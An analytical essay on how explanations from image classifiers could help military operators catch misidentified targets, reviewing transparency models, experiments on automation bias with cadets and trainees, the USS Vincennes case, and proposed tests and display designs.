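Software can also measure how far an image lies from the training examples, which sometimes reveals an object of an unknown class. This distance is a poor way to find ordinary mistakes, because an image can closely resemble the training examples and still get the wrong label. When Awais and colleagues used such distances to separate wrong labels from right ones on familiar kinds of images, the results ranged from 41% to 57%, where 50% is no better than chance.

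### Missing evidence, old data and a second source

Experts can list the parts they expect to see on each class of object, and the display can mark each part as visible, absent or hidden. Not seeing a canister counts strongly against "launcher" if the operator has a clear view of the vehicle's back, but much less if a tarpaulin covers it. The list should also cover the main rival class. If that class is "ambulance", the list could draw attention to a red cross that the classifier had ignored.

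A classifier's confidence score may stay high even when the evidence is hidden. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) tested models that label each pixel of a satellite image by type of land cover, and found that many were overconfident where clouds hid the ground. An operator who saw "rear of vehicle hidden" beside a high score would have a reason to doubt the score.

An explanation should show the time and source of the image, each of which an operator can check in about a second. The time matters because even a correct label goes out of date. A lorry travelling at 60 km/h covers 10 kilometres in ten minutes, and a different vehicle may have stopped in its place. The source can show that two apparently separate reports came from the same sensor. Probasco and colleagues warn that one sensor can flood a system with data from a single area and lead both people and software to rely on it too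 heavily.

Operators need evidence from outside the image to catch some errors. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, observes that checking the label "tank" against the sensor data is simple in concept but difficult in practice. An operator who looks at the same image again can also repeat the classifier's mistake, since a pipe that the classifier labels a canister may look like one to a person too.

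A separate source is more useful if its errors have different causes from the classifier's. Suppose a second sensor recognises 90% of military vessels, wrongly reports 10% of civilian ones as military, and makes errors independent of the classifier's. If it also reports the flagged vessel as military, the odds that the vessel is military rise ninefold. That raises the probability from 28% to 78% for an average flag in the strait, but only from 5% to 30% for a vessel that looks like the trawler. If the gantry misleads the second sensor too, its agreement is much weaker evidence. The explanation should therefore name a check that avoids the suspected error, such as an older image of the trawler in a fishing port.

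There is a legal reason to offer such a check. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that commanders must assess information from all available sources. The ICRC considers that a commander who relies on a single system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to meet this duty. It wants users to be able to challenge an output and compare it with another source, and to have time to deliberate.

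### What transparency models require

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has its own lists of what operators should see. The 2014 report by Chen, Procci and colleagues, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, set out an influential model with three levels:

- *Level 1:* what the system is doing, including its goals and proposed actions.
- *Level 2:* why it is doing so, including its reasoning and the constraints it has considered.
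- *Level 3:* what it expects to happen, including the uncertainty, its limitations and the likelihood of error.

Chen and colleagues had robots and planners for unmanned vehicles in mind. They suggest that levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short, and that a system should show the operator what information it lacks. They do not expect transparency to always increase trust, because an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

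*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, comes closer to what an operator needs to catch a misidentification. It includes the system's ability to handle the current situation and "how it might err". It also distinguishes uncertainty about how the software classifies data from uncertainty about the data themselves, which may be missing, conflicting, old or from a doubtful source. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for DARPA's research programme on explainable AI, also includes the mistakes a system can make among the things a user must understand.

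None of these specifications explicitly requires a list of error-prone features. A display for the lorry could fill all three levels without mentioning the pipe: "launcher" at level 1, "length and axles match" at level 2, and "67% confidence, less reliable in rain" at level 3. Even a warning that the system "may confuse lorries with launchers" would not tell the operator where to look.

The gap is understandable because these models cover many kinds of system, while error-prone features are specific to each classifier. But a general standard could still require developers to test for such features and show operators the relevant ones, without having to list them itself. The National Academies identify a related gap and call for research on how to help people recognise when a system is near the limits of its performance, especially when the system cannot detect this itself.

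### Does more information overload the operator?

Seven kinds of information may be too many for someone with 72 seconds per decision. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers who approved the output of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. The National Academies expect operators in fast-moving situations to rely mainly on what the display shows in real time, and longer explanations to improve their understanding for later. Warnings can also wear people out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which uses brain scans as an example, lists excessive false alarms among the ways oversight tools fail.

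Research has not settled how much information is too much. Chen, Barnes and colleagues, summarising their own experiments, report that operators consistently performed better as systems became more transparent. A review by DST Group, the Australian defence research agency, concluded that past results had "not been clear-cut" on how much information to include, or what type. The National Academies found that operators' workload rose in some studies when systems showed their uncertainty, but not in others.

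The best reply to the objection is that a display can be designed to show the information most likely to change the operator's decision. In the strait, suppose that the two possible errors are equally harmful, so the operator should treat a vessel as military only if the chance is above 50%. An operator who knew only that 28% of flagged vessels are military should dismiss all 680 flags, and would miss 190 military vessels. With the warning about the trawler, the operator would dismiss 411 flags and accept 269, missing 19 military vessels and treating 98 civilian ones as military, which reduces the total errors from 190 to 117. Theaid "length and axles match a launcher" would not change the decision if the civilian lorry matched too, so the display could leave it out.

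The value of the same warning depends on how bad each kind of error is. If wrongly striking a civilian vessel is nine times as bad as missing a military one, the chance that a vessel is military must exceed 90% to justify a strike. Neither 5% nor 64% is enough, so the warning would not justify striking any vessel, but it would show operators which flags to investigate. By checking the 269 flags on vessels that do not look like the trawler, they would examine 90% of the flagged military vessels with 40% of the work.

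Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested a form of this idea with 421 people who estimated house prices. Their software highlighted the features that gave the AI useful information missing from people's own estimates. AI advice with these highlights reduced average error by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 with an ordinary explanation and 6.0 with no explanation. The gain was small, and the researchers had made it easier to achieve by disguising two features so that only the AI could use them. The highlights were added to the ordinary explanation, so the experiment supports directing people's attention but does not show that a shorter explanation works better.

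*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests pointing people to information that the AI has used and they have not. To catch a misidentification, operators also need information that they can use but the classifier has ignored, such as the red cross.

A display that chooses content by its value would leave out a fault that nobody has tested for, because that fault would get no value. The display should therefore show "untested conditions" and "evidence hidden" whenever they apply, even if nobody can calculate how much they matter.

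## Do explanations help people catch wrong identifications?

A warning about untested conditions prevents a misidentification only if the operator acts on it. Experiments on how people respond to AI advice have measured three outcomes. *Trust* is what people report about a system, usually in a questionnaire. *Agreement* is how often they accept its output. *Error detection* is rejecting wrong labels while still accepting right ones. An explanation can increase trust and agreement without improving error detection. In an invented example, operators review 100 labels, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

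| What operators see | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | All labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 |
| An explanation that reassures | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75 |
| An explanation that exposes errors | 72 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 75 |

Both explanations raise the overall acceptance rate to 75%. The reassuring one makes operators readier to accept any label, so they reject fewer right labels but let three more wrong ones through. Only the other explanation helps them tell right from wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such decisions, measures that ability as

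d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of right labels that people accept, and F is the share of wrong labels that they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. In the table, d′ is zero in the first two rows and about 2.3 in the third. The theory treats people's general readiness to accept labels as a separate quantity, called *response bias*. To measure d′, researchers have to include wrong labels and count the responses to them separately.

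### Strike approvals by Israeli personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested explanations on military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli participants used a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. "Explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluations.

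In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, but more detailed information eliminated the gap. A reader's comment under the Schneier post, citing the paper's figures, describes the added detail as three points of source data for each strike.

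These results measure agreement with the AI's recommendations. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions any wrong recommendations, so we can't tell whether the extra approvals were good decisions. The explanations could have had the effect in the second row of the table or the one in the third. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the project's description by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, addresses the different question of whether decision-makers defer more to intelligence from AI or from human analysts.

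A participant could also accept that a building was an enemy command post and still refuse the strike because too many civilians lived next door. Participants were most reluctant in such cases, so some of their reluctance may have come from concern about who should answer for the deaths rather than doubt about the identification.

Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting and warns against reading too much into a single study. The finding counts against the common assumption that officers will defer to a machine more than to a colleague, but an experiment can reveal automation bias only if some of the advice is wrong.

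### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did include wrong advice. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians who had taken the same test in 2022. These civilians were all aged 25 or under, had some university education, and came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

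Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback and no time limit. Then they classified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and with some features partly or fully hidden. After each answer, they usually received advice, always without an explanation, and could change their minds. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

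The main results cover the five easier aircraft, where participants could always work out the right answer from the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Average score on an index of trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
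| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The fourth row measures automation bias better, because people can follow wrong advice only when they receive it. Cadets also made the error less than half as often by that measure. The two groups had almost the same trust scores, and in the researchers' statistical model, a person's beliefs about AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have shown the difference that matters most for safety.

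Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training, which includes decision-making with AI, may explain the difference, though they say the experiment cannot prove it. Or the cadets may just have been better at recognising the aircraft. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The model adjusted for practice scores and showed no effect of skill, but its outcome measure could hide one. People who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it, so their errors never counted as automation bias.

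The aversion figures need more careful interpretation because they appear to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. They count every trial in which the advice was right and the participant did not switch. Each of the 236 cadets classified five easier aircraft and received AI advice on about 44% of them, which makes roughly 519 trials. This is very close to the 516 in the table, so the researchers cannot have counted only trials where the advice contradicted the cadet.

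A rough correction is possible. If half of the 516 trials had correct advice, the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those 258 trials. If their first answer was right in 77% of them, as in practice, the advice confirmed a right answer about 199 times and contradicted a wrong one about 59 times. They therefore kept the wrong answer in about 30 of those 59 cases. By the same reasoning, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 199 times, and they switched to the wrong answer 20 times.

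On these assumptions, cadets accepted about half of the corrections that were right and a tenth of those that were wrong. So they rejected a lot of correct advice, but far less than the published percentage implies if read as a rejection rate. They could tell right corrections from wrong ones fairly well without an explanation, because they could look at the wings and tail again. The exact figures depend on how well they did under time pressure, which may have been worse than in practice.

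Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases against 4.6%). The description made little difference to civilians (11.7% against 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-founded confidence. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but information about testing helps people catch errors only if it reflects real differences in accuracy. It could not help in this experiment, because the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one.

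### The USS Vincennes

In July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this account. The system's recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The system held the correct altitude and code, but it did not give the crew an identification of "airliner" that they could read and dismiss.

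The *Vincennes* case is therefore a doubtful example of algorithm aversion. It is closer to the Patriot crew's problem with the Tornado in 2003, except that the Patriot crew saw a wrong conclusion without the facts behind it, while the crew of the *Vincennes* had access to the right facts and misread them. An explanation that lists evidence does not help an operator who, expecting an attack, misreads a rising number as falling.

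### Labels that made no detectable difference

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested operators who could see the scene directly. They recruited 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect a patrol from 500 metres away. When a person appeared on the video, the trainee had to decide whether to shoot.

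In half of the clips, the person held a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothing. In the other half, a man or a woman held a gun or a phone. The researchers overlaid text labels that imitated those of a commercial vision system. Some labels were right, some were wrong, and some clips had none. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. The first 54 trainees saw clear video. The labels seemed to have no effect on them, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for another 27.

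The trainees made the right decision in 77.6% of the clear clips and 69.4% of the blurred ones. Labels, right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect in either round. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same work by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, concludes that the trainees relied on their own eyes. It also notes that the briefing had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

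The study was too small to rule out an effect of practical importance. For the clear clips with a rifle or camera, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, but the margin of error was wide. If a trainee would otherwise decide correctly 80% of the time, the rate with a correct label could be anywhere from about 73% to 86%. The estimates for the blurred clips come from only 27 people, who watched six clips from each series. In the blurred rifle-and-camera clips, trainees did somewhat worse without labels, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

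The most telling result involved the camera, which had an unusual shape. According to the researchers' model, when the label was wrong and the person in military clothing carried a rifle, trainees decided correctly 94% of the time with clear video. When the same person carried the camera, trainees usually shot them, deciding correctly only 32% of the time with clear video and 20% with blurred video.

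A correct label could have prevented many of those errors. The statistical results show no sign that it did, but the model estimated a single effect of labels across all the clips in a series and did not test whether labels helped more with the camera than with the rifle. The trainees saw only a word beside the object. An explanation, such as a note that this type of camera looks like a weapon from the front, might have made them question what they thought they saw.

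### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Long before these experiments, researchers had studied aids that help infantry tell friend from foe. With many of these aids, a device on the rifle sends a signal and a friendly soldier's transponder replies. If no reply comes, the aid displays "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. The Patriot crew faced the same difficulty when they received no reply from the Tornado.

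In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 people use a simulated combat identification aid whose reliability varied, and told half of them how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot (their response bias, in signal detection theory) more appropriately when reliability changed. Knowing the aid's reliability stops people from shooting at every target it labels "unknown", but they cannot use a general reliability figure to work out which of those targets is a friend.

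Later work by Hollands at Canada's defence research agency suggests that disclosing an aid's bias can have mixed effects. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands describes an aid that detects targets automatically. Participants became more likely to identify targets in line with the aid's bias when researchers told them about it. The aid itself made them much better at detecting targets, whatever its bias. But if an aid reports too many targets, people who share that bias will also shoot at more things that are not targets.

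Other experiments that told people how likely an aid was to be right have had mixed results. In some, people adjusted how much they relied on the aid and did better, but in others they did not trust or rely on it even with this information.

Soldiers respond to an aid when they cannot see well. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports an experiment in which 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition at friendly and enemy targets while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was right either 100% or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had significant effects. The sample was tiny, but this is one of the few experiments in which soldiers used real weapons under time pressure.

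### Heat maps and examples in civilian studies

Most tests of visual explanations have used everyday photographs and members of the public. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) asked people to predict a classifier's answers for ordinary photographs and for unaltered ones that classifiers tend to get wrong. Without help, people tend to assume that a classifier will identify an image as they do. Heat maps and similar training images each made people better at predicting errors. Heat maps helped more, and the benefits were not additive when the two were combined.

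This task is easier than an operator's in one important way, because participants could usually recognise the object in the photograph and needed to learn only that the classifier might label it as something else. An operator looking at a blurred vehicle does not know what it is, and a heat map over the bonnet is not enough to identify it.

Harder images can reverse the result. In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested heat maps on photographs of ordinary objects and of dog breeds. Overall, showing people heat maps was no more effective than showing them similar training images. For the dog breeds, which most people cannot tell apart, people with heat maps were less accurate than the classifier on its own. Telling similar military vehicles apart is probably more like telling dog breeds apart than like recognizing ordinary objects, at least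 for the many new Maven users who are not imagery specialists.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tested their patch-matching classifier, the one that recognised the ibex, with users in 2022. People saw a photograph, a label and an explanation, and accepted or rejected the label, which is close to what an operator does. Matching patches helped them reject wrong labels more accurately than the other explanations did. But explanations sometimes led people to accept a wrong label, for example when the classifier mistook a tow truck for a cab. Both vehicles have wheels, windows and a windscreen, so the software can find real matches that don't show the label is right. The length and axles of the lorry with the pipe are misleading in the same way.

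*PCNN* (2024), a successor to that experiment, offers some of the best support for showing evidence about rival classes. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues showed users similar images from several likely classes instead of only the most likely one. The users relied less on wrong labels and made more accurate decisions. For the lorry, such a display would put pictures of civilian lorries next to pictures of launchers, and an operator might notice that one of the civilian lorries carries a pipe.

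These results are consistent with the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which people firmly rejected a faulty dog-breed classifier only when they had both a warning about shortcuts and an explanation that could reveal one. They are harder to reconcile with the product reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, where explaining the two most likely labels did not help. The results may differ because pictures from a second class gave Nguyen's users something new to compare.

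### Why people follow some advice and ignore the rest

Part of the disagreement between these studies disappears once one considers how well people could do the task alone. Suppose there are two possible classes, equally likely at the start. The operator's own judgement is right with probability a, the classifier is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, either the classifier is right and the operator wrong, which has probability r × (1 − a), or the reverse, which has probability a × (1 − r). The operator should follow the classifier if

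r × (1 − a) > a × (1 − r)

which simplifies to r > a. The better source should win.

By this rule, two people with the same opinion of an AI system can be right to treat its advice differently. A civilian who identifies 52% of aircraft correctly should follow any adviser that seems better than a coin toss, while a cadet who gets 77% right should require higher accuracy. Australian trainees with a clear view of a rifle were right 94% of the time, so they had little to gain from labels that might be wrong. Ignoring advice in that situation is sensible, even though it looks like algorithm aversion in the data.

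The rule breaks down for the camera because it works only if people know how accurate they are, and the trainees seem not to have realised that they were usually wrong about the camera. They would have kept making errors however reliable the labels were, unless they had also learned that their own judgement was unreliable.

An explanation can improve a decision under this rule by correcting the operator's estimate of r in a particular case. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time overall, and an operator who is right 77% of the time disagrees with it about a lorry carrying a long cylindrical load. The rule favours the classifier, unless the display warns that the classifier is right only 70% of the time on vehicles with such loads, in which case it favours the operator. A heat map over the whole vehicle doesn't change either accuracy rate. At most it makes the operator think r is higher,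 which would explain why explanations can increase agreement without improving error detection.

Kahn and colleagues gave wrong advice about half the time, and people who see that many errors may stay alert. Fielded systems are supposed to be right far more often. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The cadets' 8.3% could therefore be too low for an operator who has just accepted 50 correct labels in a row.

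On the other hand, people who know that researchers are recording their choices about a lethal strike may be more careful than they would be on a night shift. The press reports of twenty-second approvals concern Israeli officers in Gaza who used Lavender, a system that identifies suspected militants. These reports are hard to reconcile with the aversion in *Black Box Warfare*, an objection that a commenter under the Schneier post also raised. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. Neither side has published records of individual decisions that would settle the question.

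Experience with AI may also matter. In the survey of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias was worst among people who knew a little about AI, and lower among those who knew more. An eight-hour course could in principle teach soldiers enough to trust a system but not enough to question it, though nobody has tested this on Maven's users.

None of these experiments covers errors that operators never get to review, such as a launcher labelled "lorry" with no yellow box. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure such errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alert.

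### The missing experiment

The studies of military personnel either showed no explanations or did not report whether anyone caught an error. The studies that measured error detection with visual explanations used civilians, everyday photographs and generous time limits. In a direct test, trained operators would review a classifier's labels on realistic sensor images at a realistic pace, and the researchers would already know which features tend to cause the classifier's errors.

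Such a test needs three groups, all of which would see the label and its confidence score. The first group would see nothing else. The second would also get an explanation that is accurate but leaves out the error-prone feature, such as the note that the lorry's length and axles match a launcher's. The third would get an explanation that reveals the feature, such as the warning about pipes. The images would have to include real launchers with visible canisters, so that the researchers could count how many correct labels people rejected because of the warning.

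The comparison between the last two groups matters most. If both catch more errors than the first group, explanations may work simply by making people look for longer, in which case almost any explanation would do. If only the third group improves, the content of the explanation matters. If the second group does worse than the operators with no explanation, a convincing but incomplete explanation is a hazard, and armed forces would be better off showing operators the label alone.

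The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose operators without the warning catch 50% of wrong labels, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 70%. By the usual statistical standards, they need about 93 wrong labels in each group. If 5% of labels are wrong, which might be realistic, each group has to review about 1,860 labels. At 72 seconds per label, that takes 37 hours per group, or just under two hours for each operator in a group of 20. The researchers would need somewhat more labels than this, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

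Some of the planted errors should be caused by the ground or the viewing angle rather than the vehicle, because people may respond differently to a warning they cannot check by eye.

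## How can the explanation and its display be designed and tested?

A display can warn an operator about pipes or bare soil only after developers have found that they mislead the classifier. That work begins long before an operator sees a label and continues while the system is in use. Researchers have tried the early steps on military images. Most of the later steps, including nearly all the ideas for the display, are still only proposals.

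### Finding error-prone features

*Keeping an Eye on artificial Intelligence*, from the German radar research institute Fraunhofer FHR, mentions a project in which networks meant to classify ships in photographs analysed the water instead. Four kinds of test can reveal such faults before a classifier enters service.

| Test | What developers do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | Cover every object, then train and test a fresh copy of the network on what remains | The copy does much better than chance |
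| Target only | Black out everything except the object, then train and test a fresh copy | The copy beats the ordinary classifier in new scenes |
| Changed scene | Test on terrain, sensors and viewing angles that the training images did not include | Accuracy falls but confidence stays high |
| Left-out class | Remove a class from training, then show the classifier objects of that class | It gives them wrong labels with high confidence |

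Between them, Shaya and Awais and colleagues have run all four tests on radar images of vehicles or ships, so the tests are practical. But none of them would find the pipe. To find it, developers need a list of things that might mislead the classifier. They can draw this list from labels that analysts rejected, heat maps of known errors, and experts who know which civilian objects look military.

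Developers then need to test each suspected feature with a comparison. Suppose they photograph 200 lorries with a pipe on the back and the same lorries, in the same places, without it. The classifier mislabels 60 of the lorries as launchers when the pipe is there and 10 when it is not, so the pipe raises the error rate from 5% to 30%. Without the second set of pictures, the developers could not tell whether the pipe or something else about the lorries caused the 60 errors. If they took all the pictures in one yard, the result might not hold elsewhere, because the classifier might respond to the pipe when a lorry is on concrete but ignore it when the lorry is on grass.

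Clearing a suspect takes more images than people tend to expect. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3 / n

If a classifier makes no errors on 20 lorries carrying ladders, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14% (the approximation gives 15%). With 200 lorries, the limit falls to 1.5%.

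Developers who cannot get enough real pictures may generate artificial ones. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), advises them to check these images for features that could affect the classifier, even if a person would not notice them. For example, a pipe pasted into a photograph may look perfect to a person but have an unnaturally sharp edge that changes the classifier's label. The directive also requires tests across the whole range of conditions the system was designed for, including realistic edge cases, but lets developers choose the tests.

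### Recording what the tests find

Developers need to record these results in a form others can use. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, proposes a "system card" for AI in UK national security, with sections on legal, supply-chain, performance, security and ethical matters. It also recommends contract clauses requiring suppliers to share the information. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Ministry of Defence also favours system cards in its guidance for industry, because a card about the model alone includes too little about the setting in which people use it.

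These cards are mainly for people who buy, review or approve a system. An operator with 72 seconds needs a single entry, which the software can retrieve when it applies. An entry for the lorry might look like this (the details are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Long cylindrical load on an open lorry |
| Wrong label | Missile launcher |
| Errors with the feature | 60 of 200 |
| Errors without it | 10 of 200 |
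| Conditions tested | Daylight photographs, dry ground, viewing angles up to 30° |
| Visible to the operator? | Yes, unless the load is covered |
| Suggested check | Look for a lifting arm under the load |
| Classifier version | 4.2 |

Probasco and colleagues organise their advice to commanders around a system's scope, its data and human factors, and the entry can support each. The tested conditions show whether the classifier is working within its scope, and the counts show how much data supports the warning. The last three fields relate more to human factors. For example, if the feature were ground texture in a radar image, "visible to the operator?" would be marked "no", and the suggested check would have to use another sensor.

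The version number matters because retraining can remove one weakness and create another. The UK directive requires developers to test old and new behaviour after an update, so they could rerun the pipe comparison at that point. If they don't, the display may keep warning about a fault that no longer exists.

### Testing explanations on planted errors

Once developers have chosen a type of explanation, they could test whether it reveals errors like these by planting shortcuts in military training images, as Adebayo and colleagues did with X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they could train one copy of a network on images in which only launchers have pipes nearby, and a normal copy on images in which pipes appear with every class. They would then confirm that adding a pipe changes the first copy's labels but hardly affects the second's.

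The test needs two scores. One is s, the share of planted errors for which the explanation shows the responsible feature. The other is how often operators reject the wrong label, which should be measured separately for errors where they saw the feature (r₁) and errors where they did not (r₀). The share of wrong labels that operators catch is

C = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

Suppose the explanation shows the feature 60% of the time, and operators reject 80% of wrong labels when they see it and 30% when they don't. They catch 0.48 + 0.12 = 60% of the errors. An explanation that always showed the feature would raise this to 80%. Training operators to reject every wrong label when the feature is on the screen would raise it only to 72%, so the developers should work on the explanation first. If the explanation already showed the feature 90% of the time, operators would catch 75% of the errors. Always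 showing the feature would raise this to 80% and the training would raise it to 93%, so the developers should start with the training.

The comparison between r₁ and r₀ can mislead because explanations may be better at showing conspicuous features, which operators would have noticed anyway. To avoid this, researchers can show operators the same wrong label and randomize whether each operator's explanation includes the feature. They also have to include correct labels, because otherwise an explanation that mentioned a pipe beside every launcher would look perfect.

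Developers should test an explanation with more than one planted fault, including at least one that has no location in the image, because an explanation that always reveals a pipe may never reveal a blurred background or a radar mode. These tests still cover only the kinds of fault the developers thought of.

So far, this test has only been proposed for military operators. British projects could run it when they involve users in developing and testing a system, as the UK directive requires.

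### A screen for a submarine officer

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe the most detailed public design for a military display, intended for the officer who meets the whaling ship. The top of the screen shows the full 360° view from the periscope. Software draws a box around each vessel and shows its distance, label and confidence score. The middle shows a close-up, and a panel on the right gives the threat analysis.

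Two of the three vessels get civilian labels and need no action. The third gets a red box, and a warning covers part of the main view. The warning shows the scores for the civilian and military labels side by side and explains that one mistake could harm the submarine and the other could harm civilians. It also tells the officer that a sound decision needs more information.

The officer must click a button marked "analyse" to continue, and the software logs the click. The close-up then shows the two heat maps, one for each label. The panel on the right lists the ship's range, course and speed, and runs two simulations. If the ship is a fishing boat, it poses no military threat, but a rule for avoiding collisions applies because it is close and heading for the submarine. If it is a warship, the software predicts an attack.

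The simulations may be the best part of this design because they connect the label to the officer's decision, although the white paper gives the heat maps more credit for resolving the situation. In this scenario the officer dives to avoid a collision, and diving would probably have been a reasonable response to a warship too. If so, the officer could have acted safely without settling the identification. A display that shows this would save time whenever the possible labels lead to the same action.

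HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB want to require a click after each step, so that a later review can establish that the officer received the information. This feature is weaker, because the log records only that the officer clicked. Officers may learn to click through the steps without reading, particularly on a busy watch. A short question, such as "What is the object at the bow?", would take longer to answer but would leave evidence that the officer had looked. The log could still help investigators reconstruct what was on the screen and help developers find new error-prone features.

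The white paper reports no test of these screens with officers. HENSOLDT also has a commercial interest in the idea, and its announcement, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in military environments*, relates the scenarios directly to the company's products.

In another of the white paper's scenarios, the explanation addresses the wrong question, the legal status of each target rather than its identification. A chat assistant reports that an enemy armoured vehicle has stopped near a school. When the operator asks whether the vehicle is now an eligible target, the assistant cites the standing procedures and says it is not, because of the school. It later reports that a hostile convoy has passed set coordinates and become a valid target, which the operator verifies and approves. The assistant treats the labels "enemy armoured vehicle" and "hostile" as settled. If either label were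 wrong, a correct explanation of the rules would make the mistake more persuasive.

### When the classifier is confident and wrong

The submarine display opens its explanation only when the scores are low or close together, so it would rarely have warned anyone about the Air Force's overconfident target recogniser.

Suppose a classifier produces 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong, and the display warns the operator about labels with low or close scores.

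| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Right labels | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The warning picks out labels that are more likely to be wrong, with an error rate of 31% compared with 10% overall. But even if the operator handles all 130 warnings perfectly, 60 errors remain, and the operator sees no explanation for any of them. Warning more readily would catch some of the 60 but interrupt the operator more often, and it would still miss errors to which the classifier gives its highest scores.

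The display therefore needs triggers that don't depend on confidence. It could open an explanation when a feature from the record is present, when the viewing angle or sensor is outside the tested range, or when someone proposes to strike the object. It could also select a few confident labels at random for review. Checking 5% of the 870 labels without warnings would add about 44 reviews and find only about three errors, but it would give the unit a rough estimate of how often confident labels are wrong, which confidence scores can't provide.

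### The closer look at the camp

The white paper's scenario at the military camp uses a better trigger. An aircraft films several square kilometres around the camp, and software tracks everything that moves. The software reports two events at once on the officer's map, a fast vehicle to the south and a group of people approaching the inner perimeter to the east.

When the officer clicks on the group, a window shows similar scores for "playing" and "running" and a somewhat lower score for "digging", which is still possible. For a guard, digging could mean a buried bomb and playing almost certainly means children, so the two call for very different responses. The display also includes a note that the group is too far away to assess properly and a request for more information.

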